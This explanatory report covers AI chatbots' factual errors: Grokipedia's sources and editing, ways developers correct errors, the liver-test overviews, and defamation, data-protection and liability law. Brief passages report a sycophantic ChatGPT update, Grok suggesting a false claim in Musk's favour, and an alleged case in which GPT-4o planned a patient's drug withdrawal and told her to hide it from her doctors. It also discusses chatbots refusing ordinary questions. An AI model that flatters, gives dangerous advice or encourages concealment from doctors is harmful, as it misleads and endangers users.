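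Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and cited about twice as many sources, but the sources were worse. Of its articles, 5.5% cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. It cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers among millions of citations, but weak sources were more common in articles on controversial subjects, where they can do the most harm. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes Mantzarlis's finding that nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles on such subjects used blacklisted sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia.

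The researchers also used outside ratings of websites and found a difference in the same direction. Sites with good ratings received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. This comparison doesn't rely on Wikipedia's own list, which Musk could fairly call a poor standard for judging its rival. The paper discloses that Triedman does part-time contract work for the business that sells Wikipedia's data feed.

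Mehdizadeh and colleagues got a different count in September 2026, when they compared 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. The Grokipedia articles were longer but had fewer citations, an average of 258 per article against 337. The choice of articles probably explains much of this, because Wikipedia's editors had already added many footnotes to them over thousands of edits. Grokipedia had also changed since its launch, so the two studies measured different versions of it.

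The two studies also disagree about which site cites more scholarship. Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most cited sites than among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues had a language model classify each cited work instead of the website, so a scholarly book counted as academic even if the link led to Google Books or there was no link at all. They found that the academic share was 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. The second method is a better measure of scholarship because Wikipedia's editors cite many books. Neither study checked whether the sources support the claims.

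By February 2026, Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggested edits, according to CJR. It accepted only two-thirds of its own suggestions, compared with 70% of those from people, but a model that reviews its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that his name had never appeared in the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although it appeared several times in the batch released the day before.

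The editing then stopped. DiResta and Robertson noticed that suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks, although the site had once decided most of them within minutes. They submitted a simple one, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and got no decision. In a sample of 34,519 pages, they found no decisions after late April and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. About 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April showed no change in their text. xAI had not announced that editing had stopped.

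Grokipedia's public record of edits had also become unreliable. An apparent mass rewrite in March moved or removed the passages that old suggestions referred to, and the site then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the article still contained the change. Readers couldn't tell whether anyone was in charge, whereas Wikipedia shows who changed a sentence, when, and what objections others raised. Chatbots were still citing Grokipedia, about 356,000 times by Ahrefs' count in March, a small fraction of Wikipedia's total.

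Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September 2026, according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read what Grokipedia and Wikipedia had about him. Grokipedia's article on Adair the journalist had 5,600 words, the label "fact-checked by Grok" and 32 errors, of which only seven seemed to be pure invention. A second Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's article had 700 words and no errors. At Grokipedia's error rate, a 700-word article would have four errors, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

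One man's biography is a small sample, and Adair found flaws in Wikipedia's version. It dwells on trivial events and omits all criticism of his work, while Grok found details on obscure websites that no volunteer had looked for. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI for that kind of search. The March 2026 ban doesn't rule this out, since it covers writing articles, not finding sources. An editor who opened the pages a model found would probably notice an irrelevant one, such as the page about baseball.

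## Correcting errors after release

A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so its developer can't fix a false sentence for all later readers by editing it, as a Wikipedia editor can. The developer has to change whatever produced the false answer, then ask the question again many times to find out whether the change worked.

A *correction* is a change that makes a chatbot stop giving a particular false answer. A good one passes four tests:

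- The false answer stops.
- It also stops when people word the question differently.
- No other answers get worse.
- People who saw the error learn of it.

When a developer fixes a chatbot's error, people who already received the wrong answer normally aren't told. Suppose a chatbot tells someone on 12 October that New York's voter registration deadline was 9 October, and the developer fixes the fault on the 13th. The saved conversation still shows the wrong date, and the person may never ask again, though eleven days remain to register. Newspapers are fairly good at telling readers about such errors. A newspaper that gave the same wrong date could print the right one the next day and add a note to the online article. Many readers would miss the note, but anyone who returned to the article would find it.

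People can repeat a chatbot's error before it is corrected. In October 2025, Grok told users that a video shown by the news channel MSNBC dated from 2017. Senator Ted Cruz and others then accused the channel of lying. The video was new, and the Community Note that Grok cited was only a proposal. According to ThatsNonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, Grok was giving the right year two days later. Cruz had deleted his post by then but hadn't issued a correction.

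### Reports, prompts and blocks

Most chatbots have a thumbs-down button. Clicking it adds an unfavourable rating to data that the developer may later use in training, but doesn't by itself correct the answer. Unless the user adds a comment, the developer can't tell whether the problem was a wrong date, the tone or the length.

Users also can't report errors they don't notice. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who is wrongly reassured by a chatbot about a symptom and never connects a late diagnosis with that conversation. Even when the harm is obvious, the evidence may be missing. A 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation,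 so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him.

Once a developer knows about an error, the quickest repair is to add a line to the system prompt. OpenAI did this the night it recognised the sycophancy problem in April 2025. A line such as "New York's registration deadline is ten days before the election" should work for most wordings of the question, because the model reads it as ordinary text. But it doesn't reach other companies' products that use the same model with their own prompts. The method also becomes impractical for large numbers of errors, because a thousand corrections of 30 words each would add 30,000 words to every conversation. Nearly all of them would be irrelevant to the question, and any correction might affect an answer it wasn't meant for.

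A developer can also block a name or a topic. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, both of whom it had earlier falsely accused of wrongdoing. Such a block works however the user words the question, but it also stops true answers about that person and about anyone else with the same name. Google blocked a topic that year, and Gemini often refused questions about the British general election, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*.

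Developers have since moved away from refusals. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to web access and reports that it made chatbots more useful for some questions and more harmful for others. NewsGuard's audits give a rough estimate of both effects. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, in August 2024 the chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's prompts about false news stories and repeated the falsehood in 18%, leaving 51% that they handled properly. A year later they declined none, repeated the falsehood in 35% and handled 65% properly.

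Answering more questions explains only part of the rise in false answers. In 2024, 26% of replies that weren't refusals were false (18 of every 69). If the chatbots had answered every question at that error rate in 2025, 26% of their answers would have been false, not 35%, unless the questions they used to refuse were harder than the rest. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026, for 11 chatbots and ten false claims.

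### New pages and new training

If the error came from a web page, correcting the page can fix the answer within hours. On 12 August 2026, Google's search results listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as having died that day, although he was alive. A vandal had apparently added the date to Wikipedia. McNeal (2026) reported that afternoon, in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, that the date had disappeared from Google after Wikipedia's editors repaired the article.

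Outsiders can use this method without the developer's help. Google's AI Overviews once described secondary progressive multiple sclerosis (MS) as a stage that follows primary progressive MS, although the two are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The MS Society, a British charity, published a page answering the exact question, and the overview then became correct. Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a 2025 report by British health organisations, says that the charity found the error by chance and that charities lack the resources to keep doing this.

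Correcting a page also doesn't correct copies of it. The same report describes a Google summary that cited a dental website's copy of an article from the health company Bupa. If Bupa had fixed a mistake in its article, the summary could have kept repeating the old text.

Further training can correct the model itself, including in products without web search. The developer writes many questions and answers about the corrected fact, in varied wording, and trains the model on them. This takes longer and can damage other answers. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learned new facts slowly from such examples and, as it learned them, hallucinated more about facts it had previously got right. The study used an older model, and developers can limit the damage by mixing in other training material. They can also turn every corrected error into a test question and ask it again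 before each release, since a new model trained on the same web pages may well repeat the mistake.

### Editing a stored fact

Researchers have tried to change one fact inside a model without retraining it. The usual method treats part of the model as a lookup table. When the model processes "New York's registration deadline", one of its layers represents the subject as a list of numbers, k. The layer multiplies k by a large grid of numbers, W, and the result, v, pushes the model towards "25 days":

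W·k = v

The editor calculates a result that would push the model towards "10 days" instead, v_new, and adds a small change, Δ, to the grid so that (W + Δ)·k = v_new. The smallest such change also affects every other list of numbers, k′, that overlaps with k:

change in the result for k′ = (v_new − v) × (k·k′)/(k·k)

The last fraction measures the overlap. If a reworded question about the deadline has an overlap of 0.6, it gets 60% of the correction, which may not be enough to change the answer. If a question about New York's deadline for requesting a postal ballot also has an overlap of 0.6, it gets 60% of the correction too, though it should get none. Because the formula is the same for both, a stronger edit helps with rewordings but does more damage to neighbouring facts. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit use a Δ that leaves a sample of other facts unchanged, and *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026)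 proposes a way to predict which facts an edit will disturb.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured such side effects after 100 separate edits about well-known subjects. Two ordinary language models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, scored only 41% to 65% on other facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same. These scores are a poor basis for ranking the editing methods because they include only the edits that took hold, and the number that did ranged from 18 to 99 across the models and methods.

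An edit should also change whatever follows from the edited fact. A model that has learned the ten-day rule should tell someone on 20 October that there is still time to register. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that edited models often fail to update related facts, though larger models fail less often. Edits to famous subjects are more likely to cause logical errors, because the model has learned more about them.

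Earlier reports of success in model editing were much too optimistic. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues tested edited models by having them answer ordinary questions in their own words. Fewer than 40% of single edits worked, compared with about 96% in previous studies, which had given the model the correct answer's earlier words as it produced the later ones. After a thousand edits in a row, the methods failed badly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also calls the reported success illusory and finds that leading methods break down when a question contains the word "not". Adding a correction to the system prompt is cruder than editing the model but, for now, more dependable.

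### Whether fact-checks reach the answers

Journalists publish corrections of false claims every day, and a chatbot with web search could use them. Full Fact (2026) has been testing whether chatbots do. From February 2026, its staff asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact wrote about them. Bayley's analysis, published on 28 August, reports 39 major errors in five months, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and supposed royal quarrels. Several models still gave misinformation after the fact-check appeared.

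A wrong answer after publication is clear evidence that the correction hasn't reached that chatbot, but a right answer is weaker evidence that it has, because answers also change from day to day, as Full Fact's daily benchmark found. If a chatbot gets a claim wrong half the time, at random, and the fact-check has no effect, a quarter of the before-and-after pairs will still go from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong. The useful figure is the number of wrong-to-right changes minus the number of right-to-wrong changes. The count of 39 isn't an error rate, and Full Fact chose claims that were misleading people at the time, which are harder than most questions.

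Chatbots did better in NPR's test that summer, but the test can't show how much published fact-checks help, because nobody had asked the chatbots about the stories before NewsGuard investigated them.

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, an earlier study from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, suggests that the weak point is how chatbots find and use published articles. It tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Web search helped some models more than others, even though the verdicts were online and PolitiFact was the source they cited most. Giving the models selected evidence worked better. Newer models may search better, but a developer could also supply them with fact-checks directly.

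Errors about fake images are even harder to correct, because correcting an answer about one image doesn't help with the next. In August 2025, Full Fact reported that AI summaries in Google Lens, a tool for searching by picture, had misdescribed images spreading online. After a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon that November, Lens described a fake image as a still from a BBC report and linked to a real BBC article about the attack, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack*.

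### The liver-test summaries

In early 2025, the British Liver Trust, a charity, noticed that the ranges in Google's AI Overview for "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" were accurate only for adult men. Three of the overview's sources were American and one was Indian, and the charity warned that the figures could differ from British ones by up to a factor of ten. The overview also did not mention that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, so a patient might skip a follow-up appointment.

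In May 2025, the Patient Information Forum included the charity's example in a report that asked Google to suspend AI summaries on health in the UK until it had fixed such problems. The *Guardian* published an investigation at the beginning of January 2026. By 11 January, about eight months after the report but less than two weeks after the newspaper's story, Google had removed the overviews for that question and for a near-identical one about "liver function tests".

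At first, rewording the question brought an overview back. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* gives "lft reference range" as an example and reports that Google was reviewing such cases. Storyboard18 found no overviews for the reworded searches either, though Google still offered to put the question to AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the original searches still had no overview two days after the *Guardian* reported the removal.

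Google told the Independent that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information "not inaccurate", and that it doesn't comment on individual removals. Anyone who had already compared their results with the wrong range would have had to learn of the problem from the news.

On 29 January, the British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the change but warned that differently worded searches might still produce a misleading summary. It also cited a survey in which 49% of the Patient Information Forum's members had seen errors about their own subject in AI Overviews. In November, the charity, now called Liver UK (2026), signed an open letter to Britain's AI minister calling for safety standards and for monitoring of how AI health information affects patients. The letter had 115 signatories, according to Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health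 information*.

### A public record of corrections

No large chatbot company appears to publish how many factual errors its users report, what share it fixes or how long the fixes take. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's truthfulness advises people to verify important information but doesn't explain how to report an error. When the consumer group Which? published research on chatbots' mistakes, Google pointed to Gemini's reminders to double-check, and Microsoft said it was committed to listening to feedback, according to The Independent. Companies can be more open, as OpenAI was when it published an almost day-by-day account of how it withdrew the sycophantic update.

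DeVerna and colleagues want a system like the one for side effects of medicines, in which separate reports can together reveal a pattern. People would have a right to retrieve their own health conversations, and companies would disclose the cases they flag internally. Because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm, they also want independent researchers to have access to the products. They caution that large platforms have complied poorly with an existing EU requirement to give researchers access.

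A public correction log could apply the same idea to other subjects. Each entry would give the false claim, the correct one with its source, the dates the error was reported and fixed, and the products affected. People who had relied on an answer could search the log, as newspaper readers can check a corrections column.

One objection is that checking error reports would take too much staff time. If one in 10,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users reported an error each week, the company would get 120,000 reports a week. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 20,000 hours, the work of about 500 full-time staff. Many reports would be duplicates or wrong, so a company could reasonably log only errors that recur or could do serious harm. The liver ranges would meet both criteria.

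Privacy is a harder problem. A log doesn't need to include users' conversations, but an entry about a false accusation could spread the accusation further, so it would have to leave out the accused person's name. Notifying each user who had received a wrong answer would reach more of them than a log would. But the company would have to search saved conversations to find them, which many people would dislike, and it couldn't reach anyone who had deleted the conversation or used the chatbot without an account.

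The last objection is that there may be no single answer to correct. The Patient Information Forum found it almost impossible to get the same AI summary twice, even with identical wording. BBC journalists tested four chatbots in December 2024, and The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports the BBC's view that nobody outside the AI companies knows how common the errors are, partly because users get different answers.

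A developer can ask the question many times, in several wordings, before and after the repair, and log how often the false answer appears. If the error doesn't appear in 50 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it doesn't appear in 300 attempts, that limit falls to about 1%.

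## Legal responsibility for false answers

A developer can usually decide for itself whether to correct a false answer, unless a court or regulator steps in. American and European law have no general rule against saying something false, so a person harmed by a chatbot's answer has to show that it amounts to a particular legal wrong:

| Legal wrong | Who brings the case | What someone must prove | Effect of a disclaimer |
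|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The person or company described | Someone else received a damaging false statement; in the US, the developer was also at fault | Disputed |
| Inaccurate personal data (EU) | The person described, usually through a regulator | The data are about that person and wrong; the company must show that it took reasonable steps | Little |
| Misleading consumers | A customer or public authority | A business misled people about something that mattered to their decision | Small print rarely cures a clear false promise |
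| Negligent advice | The injured person or their family | The company owed a duty of care, was careless and so caused the injury | May show care, or shift some blame to the user |
| Breach of the EU's AI Act | A regulator | The company didn't meet the Act's requirements for that type of system | Can't replace a required level of accuracy |

A New Yorker who misses the voter registration deadline because a chatbot gave the old date would struggle to win on any of these grounds. The answer isn't about the voter and doesn't injure them, and a lost vote has no obvious monetary value.

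### American defamation cases

In the United States, a private person suing for defamation must generally show that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the group. Riehl was suspicious and found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, before trial. According to *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026), the court gave three independent reasons. A reader in Riehl's position, who knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen repeated warnings, couldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also couldn't prove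 that OpenAI was at fault or show any damages.

The disclaimer helped OpenAI, but Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader. Tedone doubts that courts will give such warnings as much weight when people trust chatbots more. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, also points out that the court gave OpenAI credit for following industry practice, although OpenAI is large enough to set much of that practice itself.

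Unlike in Walters's case, readers apparently believed a false answer about Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, and acted on it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after Google searches showed them a claim that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued it. Wolf River also alleges that the sources cited by Google's AI Overview didn't contain the claim, according to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*. The company sued Google in March 2025, and the case was still undecided that November.

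The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot had falsely placed him at the 2021 US Capitol riot. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on political bias in its AI, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. He then sued Google for $15 million over 22 statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record.

In July 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, Judge Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as long as they were possible, including that Google's AI had generated an admission that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the output of an AI he called unreliable. The objection is a good one because a chatbot can also invent figures about itself, but the judge deferred the question.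 The judge also declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of what warnings users had seen.

Starbuck says he wrote to Google's lawyers twice before the first of the 22 statements appeared. James Keene, an author, makes a similar argument in a federal case in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that AI Overviews allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says he complained in May 2025, Google privately apologised, and new false claims were still appearing in September 2026. That month a judge let part of the case proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

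A complaint makes actual malice easier to prove because the company can no longer say it didn't know about the false statement. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and knowing about one false answer isn't the same as knowing about the next. Starbuck must also show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the individuals responsible for the answers acted with actual malice. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

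Websites in the US have a broad defence called Section 230, which stops courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) explains that this suited platforms that merely relayed people's posts. The defence fits a chatbot poorly because the company's own software writes the answers. Daily Journal found that no court had explicitly extended the defence to AI-generated answers.

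### German rulings on Grok and AI Overviews

In Germany, anyone who makes a damaging factual statement generally has to prove that it is true, and a claimant can get an order to stop it without proving malice. After xAI's chatbot Grok wrote that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact, a Hamburg court treated the statement as xAI's own and issued a preliminary order against the company in September 2025.

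Munich Regional Court I (2026) reached the same conclusion about Google in May. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a publisher's name. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices for phone calls that never took place, and ties to other dubious companies. None of the pages it cited connected the publisher with those companies.

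German courts normally require a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because people need search engines to use the internet and operators can't investigate every page. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, since people can search without them and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. The publisher had also complained twice, and a similar overview still appeared eight days after the first complaint.

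Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can be defamatory even if the article below it corrects the impression. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. But the court noted that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning inside the text might still help a company's defense.

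The court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said the text had already disappeared. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the court found this insufficient because the system could generate something similar at any time. The ruling was preliminary, and Connor reports for the broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal.

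Other German judgments have favored Google. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by surgeons in September 2025 because it found that the overview, read in full, wasn't false. The court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview. In June 2026, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's trademark claim over overviews that listed cheaper imitations. It found that users would see the text as a summary of other websites, and that a search result supported each statement.

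These rulings conflict less than they seem to, both because they involve different areas of law and because a developer is safer when its AI's answer stays close to its sources. An unsupported answer may still be true, but if it is false, the developer can't say someone else wrote it. Xu and colleagues found unsupported claims in AI Overviews often enough to justify automatic checks.

### Inaccurate personal data

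The Munich publisher couldn't use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people but not companies. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay, and be able to show that it complies. The person described doesn't have to prove malice, financial loss or even that anyone else saw the answer, so Walters would have had a better case under the GDPR.

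The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it, which would also block other information about the person. The second, in March 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children, alongside true details such as his home town. Neither complaint is known to have led to a fine.

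noyb argues that a company can't comply by telling users that the data may be wrong. European data-protection authorities took much the same view in a 2024 report on ChatGPT. They found that warnings help users interpret its answers but aren't enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. It is harder to decide what counts as a reasonable step, since developers can't yet reliably remove a single fact from a model. Blocking a false murder accusation seems reasonable even if it also blocks some true answers. Blocking everything about a politician because of a wrong birthday does not.

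### False promises and dangerous advice

A business that puts a chatbot on its website is generally responsible for what the chatbot tells customers. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The airline pointed out that another page on its site gave the correct rule. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him, finding that he had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invent.

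Public authorities can also sue over what a developer says about its chatbot. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe despite harms that included dangerous medical advice. On this theory, the main false statement is OpenAI's own description of the product. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes helps OpenAI only if it gives people a fair idea of the danger.

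Families and patients have brought negligence claims over chatbots' medical advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who died, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication over 25 days and advised her to hide this from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. These allegations are unproven.

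Causation is often the hardest part to prove, because the company can argue the person would have made the same choice anyway. American courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for bad advice. In 1991, an appeals court ruled that a publisher had no duty to check a mushroom guide whose readers had been poisoned. A chatbot that writes a withdrawal plan for one patient is more like a doctor than a book, and a general warning at the bottom of the screen seems a weak defense when the advice is that specific.

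In the EU, a new directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The company can't exclude its liability with a disclaimer. It is unclear whether a false answer counts as a defect, because the directive doesn't treat information alone as a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court decided under the old rules that a newspaper wasn't defective even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

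### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate, and requires their makers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The Act doesn't set a minimum percentage. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, mark exams, assess people's credit or help judges apply the law, as well as AI in products such as some medical devices.

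This duty doesn't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Under the Act, a general chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone asks it about medicine or voting. Its developer has to document the underlying model and make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but the Act sets no standard for the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. A company that builds a recruitment tool on the same model will have to meet the accuracy duty for that tool. Someone harmed by a breach can complain to a regulator but, as the Munich judges noted, has to rely on other laws to seek a remedy in court.

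### Two proposals for a general duty

Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 to fill such gaps with standards against negligent falsehoods. A standard would apply to what an AI system said, whether or not anyone could prove harm. They reasoned that tracing the effects of a statement is expensive and that some victims never learn they were misled. Certification bodies would assess whether a system was reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that someone had challenged. Either industry or government could set up these bodies. Evaluation would take place before and after release.

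Supporters of holding AI to a stricter standard than people argue that penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for software. They also argue that evaluators can monitor an AI system more closely than a person, and that an AI's right to lie matters less than a person's.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), worry more about answers that are nearly right. They use the term *careless speech* for confident, plausible answers that contain subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. One such answer may do no noticeable damage, but they argue that millions of them gradually make shared knowledge worse and more uniform. Existing law doesn't address this harm because it covers particular injuries, such as damage to someone's reputation.

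The duty they propose would require developers to align models with reliable sources, make those sources more varied and representative, and use open, democratic processes to do it. They found similar duties in science, education, archives and libraries, but few that bind private companies. The most promising precedent they found was a German ruling on Google's autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court has since gone further by treating an AI Overview as Google's own statement, but it still required a victim whose reputation had suffered.

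New York's deadline shows how the proposals differ. If a chatbot with web search answers 9 October, that is a negligent falsehood, and an adjudicator could settle the matter by checking the county's election calendar. If it answers 24 October without mentioning that a mailed form may need an earlier postmark, that is closer to careless speech. A duty to avoid careless speech covers more of what goes wrong in practice, but it is much harder to enforce because somebody has to decide how much an answer may leave out. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that these harms are hard to measure.

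### Objections and narrower duties

In the US, a general duty of truthfulness would face a constitutional challenge. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely by being false. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. Laws against defamation and fraud survive because they target specific harms, so a duty covering negligent medical advice would be easier to defend than one covering careless speech in general. Evans and colleagues reply that their standards would restrict only AI systems, but people also have an interest in what those systems are allowed to tell them.

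In the Georgia case, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. The court answered that under such a rule nobody could operate a language model, however careful they were.

Liability can also make a developer withhold useful answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about welfare benefits. A right answer is worth €20 to the user and €1 to the developer, while a wrong one costs the user €100. Users gain an average of €14 per answer (0.95 × €20 − 0.05 × €100). If the developer has to pay for every error, it loses an average of about €4 per answer (0.05 × €100 − 0.95 × €1) and will probably stop answering. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could encourage excessive restrictions. The Munich judges weren't persuaded, because Google hadn't shown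 that liability would make AI search impossible, but many useful answers could still be lost.

The most troubling objection, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is that political interests could capture a body that judges truth and use it for censorship or propaganda. This is easy to imagine, since the US executive order on "truth-seeking" AI contains political claims of its own. Even an honest body might entrench today's beliefs. Evans and colleagues suggest that the body should target only egregious falsehoods, leave AI systems free to propose unconventional theories, and avoid relying heavily on its earlier decisions. These safeguards should help an honest body stay open to new evidence, but they would do less against a captured one, which could decide for itself what was egregious.

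A legal duty that covers only a developer's procedures avoids much of this danger. A regulator could require the developer to test its chatbot, publish the error rates, and compare a disputed answer with its sources within a fixed time. The regulator would check whether the developer had done these things, without ruling on most of the answers. Grünecker sees European rules moving towards "managed responsibility" of this kind. However, a company can complete all the required steps and its chatbot can still give false answers. Requiring the company to ask the chatbot the disputed question again several hundred times after a repair would make that harder.

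Lawmakers could also limit a legal duty of accuracy to areas where someone already has the authority to settle the facts. Election dates are a good candidate because the legislature sets them, and a chatbot could check the official calendar or refer the voter to it. Drug doses are another, since regulators approve them and errors can kill. This limit would exclude most careless speech, including one-sided summaries of history or economics, but an official judge of truth would also be most dangerous on those subjects.
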